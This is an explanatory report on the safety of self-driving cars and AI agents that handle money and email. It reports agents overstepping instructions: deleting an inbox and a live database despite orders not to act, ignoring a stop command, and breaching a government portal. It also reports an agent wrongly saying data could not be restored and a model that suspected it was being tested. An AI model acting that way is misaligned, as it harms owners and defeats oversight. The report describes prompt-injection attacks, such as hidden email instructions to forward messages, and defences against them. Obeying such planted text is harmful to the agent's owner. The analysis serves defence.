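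### Tesla's robotaxis and raw crash rates

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could intervene. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported 14 crashes by February 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs calculated a rate of one crash every 55,000 miles, based on nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles. The article compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes the robotaxis appear to crash about nine times as often.

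Most of that gap comes from the way the two sides are counted:

- The human figure appears to count crashes, but the Tesla figure counts crashed vehicles. Two cars that hit each other make one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, or one every 300,000 miles.
- The human figure includes freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. On the city streets in the IIHS study, a human driver had a police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles.
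- The robotaxi figure includes bumps too small for anyone to report to the police. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough, as in the IIHS study, there would be about two in 500,000 miles. That is also one every 250,000 miles.

On these assumptions, Tesla's robotaxis crash about as often as human drivers. But more than 22% of their crashes may have been serious enough to report, because NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, just before the service began. If all nine were, the rate would be more than four times the human one. The employees on board presumably also prevented some crashes. Nine crashes are too few to estimate the rate more precisely.

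The same mistake would make Waymo look dangerous. Its driverless cars had 372 reported incidents over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, or 7.4 per million miles. That is almost four times the national rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, yet Waymo did 68% better than human drivers in the careful comparison. Waymo's raw rate is more useful for comparison with Tesla, whose nine crashes work out at 18 per million miles under looser reporting rules. The mileage is approximate, but these figures suggest that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing more often than Waymo's.

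Federal data can mislead in other ways. Jang found that Waymo's reports list the operator of a driverless car as "none", whereas reports from Cruise, a former rival, listed a remote operator. A researcher who searches for "none" will therefore find almost only Waymo cars. Whether a car was towed is also a poor sign of a crash's severity, since companies may tow a lightly damaged robotaxi because it can't drive itself back.

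In May 2026 Tesla stopped withholding the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote employee was driving in two of the crashes. One car went up a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at a construction site. Readers who saw only a crash count would have blamed the software for both.

Crash details matter just as much for the Cybercab, a Tesla built to carry passengers without a driver. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covered its first two months of service. According to Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the Cybercab was moving at about 5 miles an hour or less in the four crashes in driverless service. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests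 with a driver on board.

### Other companies, other roads

Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo's cars on the roads where they have driven. It doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis, which use different sensors and software, are safe, or that a language model can safely pay bills. Cruise also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, and 35% of its reported crashes were serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise published too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

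Several driverless systems may share some safe driving behaviors. Jang found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. The estimate was similar, though much less certain, when the dominant operator's cars were excluded. But the study compares types of crash, not how often crashes happen, so a company whose cars crash often could show the same pattern.

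Waymo's own record also has gaps. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS study happened. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones. Its results have so far held steady as it added airports and Atlanta. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, told Waymo (2026) that this strengthens its conclusions. The software also keeps changing, and about 50 million of the 271 million miles were driven from April to June 2026.

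Tesla has long argued that its approach will transfer easily to new places, because its cars rely on cameras and AI and don't need detailed local maps. But the Reuters investigation found that the company had been preparing its robotaxi areas with labour-intensive local safeguards, which staff said would be impossible to provide on a large scale. If so, even a good record in Austin would be weak evidence of how safely a Tesla would drive itself in a town without those safeguards.

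A city considering a new robotaxi service needs that company's own crash and mileage data. Companies must currently report crashes, but only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the current system cannot monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles each month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising.

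## Common sense in unusual situations

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet in the autumn of 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. A system can handle unusual situations badly and still have a good average, because such situations make up a tiny share of the miles a car drives or the tasks an agent does.

People usually get through such situations with common sense, which can fail in at least three ways:

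- An agent can miss an obvious fact about the world, such as that $300 does not buy $450,000 worth of anything.
- It can misread what someone would want, for example by deleting the emails of a person who asked for help tidying an inbox.
- It can fail to notice that it should stop and ask, and carry on when something has plainly gone wrong.

An accident often involves more than one of these failures, but their remedies differ. Better records can supply a missing fact, but they don't help when an agent has the facts and carries on anyway.

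### Missing an obvious fact

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent cryptocurrency tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Its maker had given it a wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and freedom to trade. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged online.

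*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's maker, pashpashpash, rules out an attack and traces the loss to a crash. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that stores an agent's current conversation separately from its lasting notes. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to write down anything important, then summarises the older messages. This conversation failed before it reached that length. A tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, the model's provider rejected every further request, and the maker had to start a new session. The agent read the old transcripts and resumed its routine, but it did not recover the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens.

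The agent then bought about $300 worth for the next stranger, checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent it all. At that day's price, $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 tokens, and the balance was about 1,500 times that. The lost record explains why the agent didn't know where the tokens came from, but not why it accepted the number. A person who had forgotten the gift would probably still have wondered how $300 had bought so many tokens.

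The real loss was probably well below $450,000, because selling 5% of a new token's supply would have pushed its price down. The maker says the publicity also lifted the token's value back above its earlier level within an hour, though money lost from a savings account is unlikely to be recovered that way.

### Misreading what people want

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and wait. Waymo's cars recognised the buses and slowed or stopped, but then drove on too early.

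Waymo's filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The company had programmed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved to clear a path. Making room for a bus is considerate in almost any other situation, but here the bus driver needed everyone to stay still.

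By early December the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that in one case the car drove past while a student was still in the road. No collisions occurred. Waymo identified the fault in October, began installing a fix on November 5, and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

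Human drivers set a low standard, with more than 45 million illegal passes of stopped school buses in a school year, according to an estimate based on a 2024 survey of American school bus drivers. Checking Peña's claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered, which the recall report does not give. An important difference is that careless drivers each pass a bus for their own reasons, whereas a single software release gave thousands of cars the same fault within weeks.

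A software agent made a comparable mistake with an email inbox. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw summarised the conversation to save space and left out her instruction.

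The agent then began deleting hundreds of emails. Screenshots published by Futurism show it proposing to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep, and continuing after Yue told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database more cautiously describes an attempt to delete her emails.

A harness can prevent this fault by storing such rules outside the conversation. But common sense matters most when an instruction is missing. A human assistant who had forgotten Yue's exact words would still have guessed that she wanted to look at the list first, and would have stopped the moment she objected.

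### Not stopping to ask

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to SFist. The car had already detected the hazard, so better sensors would not have prevented this. On faster roads, its software did not reliably stop the car when the water ahead might be too deep.

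Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. While it worked on a permanent fix, it kept its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. On May 20 storms hit Atlanta, and another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that the water had risen before forecasters issued a flash flood advisory. A passenger told the paper that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice. Within days Waymo had suspended service in six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

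Software agents have also continued despite clear signs that they should stop. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He wrote on X that it had deleted his company's live database, with records on more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then did. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, but only as a matter of goodwill.

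The harm can affect people who have no connection to the agent's user. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A human assistant who reached a restricted part of a government health system would normally go back and ask whether the task was worth pursuing.

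### When the system does ask

Asking for help is only useful if someone gives the right answer in time. On January 12, 2026, about two months after Waymo's school bus fix, one of its cars met a bus loading students on a street in Austin. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

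Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The car had detected its own uncertainty and stayed stopped while other drivers broke the law. The person in Michigan who was there to supply the obvious fact missed it. Still, the car's cameras had a closer view of the bus than that person did, and a cautious driver who suspected that children were boarding would have waited regardless of the answer.

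On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had correctly programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm before they crossed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars blocked traffic while they waited.

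SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure may count stops rather than separate cars, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

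Waymo told the city that it employed 70 remote operators, or one for every 43 cars even if all of them were on shift. That may be enough on a normal day, when cars need help at different times and for different reasons, but in a blackout they all need it at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer confirmations from operators. This leaves more decisions to the cars' software.

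A company therefore has to decide how readily its system should stop. SFist suggested that the flood fault was probably an overcorrection, because earlier Waymos had stopped in traffic for small puddles. The same problem arises with payments. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is truly strange, and an agent queries 95% of strange payments but also 2% of ordinary ones. Over 1,000 payments, it would raise:

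- queries about strange payments: 1 × 0.95 = about 1
- queries about ordinary payments: 999 × 0.02 = about 20

Only about one query in 22 would concern a real problem, so the customer would soon start approving them without reading them. If the agent queried only 0.1% of ordinary payments, roughly half its queries would concern real problems. Recognizing ordinary bills is therefore nearly as important as spotting strange ones.

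### Tests of everyday reasoning

AI models have caught up with people on one test of common sense after another. HellaSwag, a benchmark from 2019, asks which of four sentences best continues a description of an everyday scene. People got about 95% right, and the best model at the time got less than half. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 95% in 2023.

SimpleBench, which the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained launched in 2024, is harder because its questions contain distractions. In one example, someone drops ice cubes into a pan while frying an egg, and the question asks how many whole cubes remain a few minutes later. The numbers invite a calculation, but the ice has melted. The published scores were:

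| Who took SimpleBench | Score |
| --- | --- |
| People (a sample of nine) | 83.7% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, 2024 | 41.7% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 76.4% |

Models have improved a great deal since November 2025, so the best may well have passed the human score by now. That score is imprecise because it comes from only nine people.

A model's SimpleBench score would probably not have predicted the accidents above. SimpleBench questions include every fact a model needs to work out, for example, that ice melts in a hot pan. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, had lost the record of what its wallet held along with an old conversation, and Yue's agent lacked an instruction.

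The tests also measure what a model can work out when someone asks, which may differ from what it does while pursuing a goal. For example, some of the models that Ling and colleagues tested refused to break an investment cap when asked but broke it when pursuing a target. And a multiple-choice test gives no credit for stopping to ask, because one of the listed answers is always right.

The Princeton finding that most models' confidence is a poor guide to their errors is more relevant, since an agent that can't tell when it is failing has little basis for calling a person. A more direct test would be to plant something absurd in a routine job, such as a balance 1,500 times too large, and count how often the agent paused. Testers would also need to count needless pauses on ordinary jobs, because otherwise an agent that queried everything would get a perfect score.

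These scores are weak evidence of how self-driving cars will behave. Waymo's failures came from how its driving software weighed competing rules, which a written quiz for language models does not test.

### Will the unusual cases run out?

Optimists can point out that engineers could find the cause of each of these failures. Waymo recorded the first early departure from a school bus on September 22, 2025, and had updated every affected car by November 17. A Waymo update improves the whole fleet, unlike a near miss, which teaches only the human driver who had it.

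The fleet also meets rare situations far sooner than any person does. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would expect to meet it about once in 770 years. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so they would have met it about five times.

Pessimists can reply that there may be too many kinds of strange situation for the software to learn one at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each comes up once in a billion miles. The fleet would meet each kind only about once every five years, but it would meet one of the 1,000 every million miles, or about 50 times a quarter. Nearly all of these situations would be new to the software.

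Waymo's recent history gives the pessimists a good deal of support. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the school bus fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that holds, the problem may be largely solved, but several months later than the company first claimed. Citations are also an incomplete measure, since a car gets one only if somebody records and pursues the violation.

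In a separate recall, NHTSA warned that 3,871 Waymos might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Audacy reported that federal investigators were also reviewing cases in Austin of vehicles driving past lowered railway crossing arms and of one going the wrong way on a university campus. Waymo did not answer when the AJC asked how its cars would handle a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Weather alerts can keep cars away from a storm, but they can't warn of a burst main, so the car has to recognise deep water itself and stop.

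Some fixes have caused new problems. The school bus fault came from a change to how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the confirmation requests that jammed San Francisco's streets began as a precaution. This is a stronger argument against the optimists than the number of odd situations, because it means that fixing more faults does not guarantee fewer failures in future.

A statistical method called Good–Turing estimation offers a rough way to tell who is right. It estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind from the share of past incidents that were the only one of their kind. If a company had logged 200 incidents and 30 were one of a kind, the next incident would have about a 15% chance of being new. If that share fell year after year, it would support the optimists. The method assumes that conditions stay the same, so a company would need to restart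 the count after a major software change or a move to a snowy city.

Both sides could be partly right, because new kinds of failure might keep appearing forever while the harm per mile keeps falling. Waymo's injury record suggests that its cars' odd mistakes have so far done much less harm than the ordinary mistakes they avoid would have. But a low average rate of harm does not settle what a company should do about a fault it already knows about. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board buses, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend service in such a case, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars instead.

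The optimists' case is much weaker for software agents that handle money and email. Waymo owns all its cars, can update every one, and must report crashes to a regulator. By contrast, the accidents involving Lobstar Wilde and Yue's inbox became public because the owners chose to post about them. Lobstar Wilde's maker believes OpenClaw's developers had already fixed the bug behind the software crash, but the agent was running an older version.

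## Fraud and manipulation aimed at AI agents

The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens had simply asked for money. Others will use trickery, because an agent with access to an account can spend its owner's money and also reads text that anyone can write. An agent paying an electricity bill may read the owner's inbox, the company's website and a few adverts. A fraudster who can't get into the owner's bank account can therefore try to trick the agent by sending the owner an email.

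### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions that the agent's owner may not be able to see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the owner had asked it to.

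A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from everything else. Ordinary banking software doesn't have this weakness in the same form, because it treats whatever a customer types in the "payee" box as a name, however it is worded. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

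An attack can also do damage without taking control of the agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that planted text made agents worse at the tasks their users had given them. For example, an agent might fail to pay a bill, and the customer might see no other sign of the attack.

### Stolen logins, false agents and persuasive sellers

A company that stores logins for millions of customers is a better target for hackers than any single customer. In August 2025 hackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites, and used them to copy customer records from Salesforce, a sales database. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft exposed more than 700 organisations. The tokens were a form of scoped permission, so Salesforce and Drift's owner could cancel them all at once, whereas if Drift had held passwords, every client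 would have had to change its own password.

Forgotten permissions increase what a thief can take. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello, technology chief at the IT company SHI, says that people grant access to solve one problem and never revoke it. Mauriello wants banks to make such permissions expire automatically.

A thief's software can pose as a customer's assistant when it contacts a bank. This is hard to detect, since half the banks in Darwinium's survey couldn't tell good agent traffic from bad. The software can also pose as a seller or a helpful fellow agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to agents that hold payment credentials, cites an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform paid each other over $3 million with nothing to verify the work or hold the money until delivery.

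OpenAI tested how agents respond to manipulation by strangers. It gave them a browsing task and a message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The newer GPT-6 Astra, which powers Dots, followed them in none.

Sellers have a milder motive, and much of what they do may be legal. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents favoured products that were in certain positions on the page or had an endorsement badge, and that a seller could gain sales by rewording a description. A filter that looks for planted commands won't catch ordinary sales language, such as a page that calls a $90 kettle the sensible choice for careful buyers.

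Some sellers may go further and plant instructions in the documents that AI models read. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this on six industrial tasks, and 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. In procurement, where a company chooses what to buy, attempts to falsify the model's output worked 74% of the time. ConsumerAffairs reported that banks including NatWest and Bank of America also worry that an agent could be led to a payment method with weaker protection, which would make a bad purchase harder to reverse.

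### How often attacks succeed

The security firm Gray Swan runs the closest thing to a common test of how well AI models resist manipulation, which it built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Gray Swan collects attacks that people submitted in public competitions, keeps about 1,800 that worked on many models, and tries them on new models. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as data theft or an unauthorised payment. The usual score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries.

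Anthropic acknowledges that testing a new model against a fixed set of attacks can make it look more resistant than it is, because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan also built Shade, an AI attacker that learns from its failures. Anthropic had the latest version practise on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 tries at each of the same 40. This is far more help than a real attacker would normally get. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks developed against an older Claude model.

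OpenAI tested Dots on 100 simulated email inboxes, each of which received 500 messages, including 166 attacks. In a second test, an AI attacker repeatedly rewrote a single email based on how Dots responded, making 2,638 attempts in all.

| Test | Agent or model | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, at least once in 15 tries | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
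| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Same | Most models from Anthropic's rivals | 24% to 53% | Anthropic |
| Latest Shade attacker, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% of tries, or 12.8% with a filter on incoming text | Anthropic |
| Older attacks, browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6% of tries, or none of 1,100 with the strongest safeguards | Anthropic |
| Attack emails | Dots | None of 16,600 | OpenAI |
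| Emails rewritten after each failure | Dots | None of 2,638 | OpenAI |
| Planted text in various tasks | Average of 19 models | 19.6% | *INFUSE* |

Two other independent tests, both from May 2026, also found higher attack success rates than the developers' best results. *LivePI* (2026) found that email attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that attacks hidden in tools and other parts of the agent's environment succeeded in 54.7% of trials against GPT-5.4 and 75.1% against Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

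Much of the spread comes from the age of the models and the strength of the attacker, so no single figure describes "AI agents". The type of task also matters. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over several kinds of task, and the figure was 4.1% when the agent operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, which is closer to how an agent uses an unfamiliar shop. Comparisons between companies are also rough because Shade was developed against Claude models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against using it to rank models from different makers.

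The zero failure rates for Dots may understate the risk, because OpenAI generated the attacks with a version of GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it uses to train its models to resist. An unfamiliar attacker might do better. OpenAI's human testers did find weaknesses, though their attacks typically needed elaborate preparation, plus either a very permissive instruction from the owner or advanced techniques across several channels. The emails also went to only 100 inboxes. If each inbox counts as one trial, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

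Models may also behave better in tests than in real use. Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced 5.1 in November, was more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

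### What a 1% success rate means

A success rate of 1% means that one attack in a hundred works, which is very different from one page in a hundred causing a loss. The owner's risk also depends on how many pages contain an attack. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages and emails a year, or about 27 a day, and each attack has an independent chance of working:

| Share of pages with an attack | Attacks met in a year | Chance of at least one success, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
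| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 on average | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% | 10% |

At one attack per thousand pages, a 1% success rate would compromise about 96,000 of every million agents each year. Many of these attacks would only obtain an address or spoil a search, not empty an account. But the share of pages with attacks could rise, because fraudsters will have much more reason to plant them once millions of agents can pay. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described an earlier 1% result for Anthropic's browser agent as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

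The table probably overstates the risk from repeated attacks, because an attack that fails once tends to fail again. On an older Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), but the measured figure was 63%.

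### People fall for fraud too

Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That is about $47 per adult, and many victims never report their losses. In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance counted £1.17 billion stolen through payment fraud in the same year. Fraudsters tricked victims into sending about £450 million of that themselves, which is the closest human equivalent to prompt injection.

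These totals don't show how often any one attempt works. A study at UC San Diego Health gives a better idea. Over eight months, researchers sent ten fake phishing emails to about 19,500 employees. Fewer than 2% clicked on the least successful email, a request to update a password, but about 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one.

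A click is a much smaller mistake than a payment, so the study doesn't prove that agents are safer. Still, the best agents of late 2026 may well resist a single deceptive email better than a busy employee. But they also read far more of these emails, including hidden text that no person would see. An agent could also protect its owner from some frauds, for example by noticing that an invoice from the electricity company gives a new account number.

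### One weakness in millions of agents

Fraud against people is slow partly because people differ. A letter that fools one pensioner may not fool the next, and the fraudster can't tell who will be fooled without writing to both. Copies of the same AI agent are much more alike. Anthropic points out that an email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

The average success rate of fraudulent messages is a poor guide to the damage they could do when many people use the same AI agent. Suppose a fraudster has 100 different messages and a million targets. If each message fools a random 1% of people, sending any one of them will catch about 10,000 victims. If the targets all use the same agent, and one message always fools it while the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%. But the fraudster can subscribe to that agent, test all 100 messages in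 private, and send only the one that works, which would catch all million targets.

Real agents differ in their owners, memories and connected accounts, and the same model may respond differently to the same text on two occasions. Using several companies' models would also help, though less than it might seem. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* developed all its attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the 75.1% success rate came from using them on a Google model.

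The similarity between agents also helps defenders. A company that sees the same suspicious email in a thousand inboxes can block it everywhere and correct the model for every customer, which is faster than teaching a million people to recognize the scam. But agents read mail within minutes of its arrival, so a fix that takes a day may come after most of the payments have been made.

### Defences and their cost

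Some defences are designed to separate outside text from the owner's instructions. Developers train models on simulated attacks, and OpenAI reports that this training cut the attacks' success rate on its internal test from 3.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra. Microsoft marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, a technique it calls spotlighting. Anthropic runs filters, which it calls probes, on tool output before the model acts on it.

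Outside text is hard to filter because owners want their agents to act on some of it. An electricity bill for $118 due Friday, or an email giving a landlord's new bank details, may be genuine or fraudulent. A filter strict enough to stop every suspicious request would also stop some real ones, which owners would have to handle by hand.

Filters can also miss attacks. Against the latest Shade attacker, Anthropic's probes cut the success rate on each try by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the version of the test without filters, every successful attack came through an unrelated safeguard, which passes requests that look like dangerous hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model was much easier to fool. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

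The other approach is to restrict what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. In Anthropic's strongest setting, a second program checks each action before it happens. Under a simpler rule that Meta published in 2025, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted text, seeing private data, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. A person or some other reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three, such as one that pays bills from an inbox.

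*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes a stricter design. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a fixed plan. A second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from. If the plan is to pay the electricity company already on file, a planted message couldn't add a new payee. It could still corrupt the amount, so a spending limit is useful.

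With that protection, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The defence works best when the owner's request settles the plan in advance, as with paying the same eight companies each month. It is less suited to finding a cheap hotel in an unfamiliar town, because the agent has to change its plan in response to what strangers have written.

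## Whether limits and human approval contain the damage

No defence will stop every attack or mistake, so a customer also needs to know how much a single failure could cost. Spending limits can cap that amount, as long as the bank or card network enforces them. Leaving enforcement to the agent is risky, because agents in the Bank-World tests sometimes paid before they had approval. Human approval is a weaker safeguard, because people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. Neither safeguard works for driving decisions in a moving car, because they don't involve spending and can't wait for a person to approve them.

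### What each limit stops and misses

The simplest limit is a separate account with a small balance. An agent can lose everything in that account but can't touch money elsewhere. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, recommends this arrangement in Kiplinger, along with real-time alerts. A separate account doesn't contain the loss if it has an overdraft or is automatically topped up from the customer's main account. It also protects only money, so an agent that can use the customer's inbox can still send a damaging email.

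A cap on each payment stops a single large mistake, such as paying $1,180 for a $118 electricity bill. It doesn't stop the agent from paying the $118 bill ten times. Preventing that requires a monthly cap on total payments. Neither cap stops a payment of the right size to the wrong company.

A list of approved payees does stop that, and it blocks most theft by strangers, provided the agent can't add names to the list. It doesn't stop wrong amounts or duplicate payments to companies on the list. Approving an electricity company lets the agent pay only for electricity, but approving a large online shop lets it buy almost anything, including gift cards that a thief could resell.

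A payment within every cap can still go beyond what the customer agreed to. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If its agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller, the agent saves money but exceeds its authority. Many companies already add human checks to their limits, and in one survey cited there, 57% of finance chiefs required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

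A delay gives the customer time to cancel. A bank might hold the first payment to any new payee for a day. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. But a delay can make a bill payment late or lose the customer a hotel room, and it doesn't help if nobody looks at the payment in the meantime. Alerts get the customer's attention but often arrive after the money has gone, so delays and alerts work much better together.

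Logs help a customer find out what happened and prove it, but they don't prevent damage. The bank's record is better evidence than the agent's own report, which may be wrong. Revoking the agent's access stops further payments but can't recover money already sent or data already copied. Revocation should also work through the bank, since a misbehaving agent may ignore instructions to stop, as Summer Yue found when she tried to stop hers from her phone.

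### A $300 account and a $20,000 login

Suppose one customer gives an agent a prepaid account holding $300, capped at $100 per payment, and another gives an agent the login to a bank account holding $20,000.

| | $300 prepaid account, $100 cap | Login to a $20,000 account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a $45 phone bill | Yes | Yes |
| Order $80 of groceries | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a $118 electricity bill | Not in one payment | Yes |
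| Pay $1,500 in rent | No | Yes |
| Move $10,000 to a better savings account | No | Yes |
| Worst loss from one payment | $100 | $20,000 |
| Worst loss in total | $300 | $20,000 or more |

The second customer could lose more than $20,000 if the login also gives access to an overdraft or a linked savings account. The bank's daily transfer limits might slow a thief down but would not necessarily stop one who had several days.

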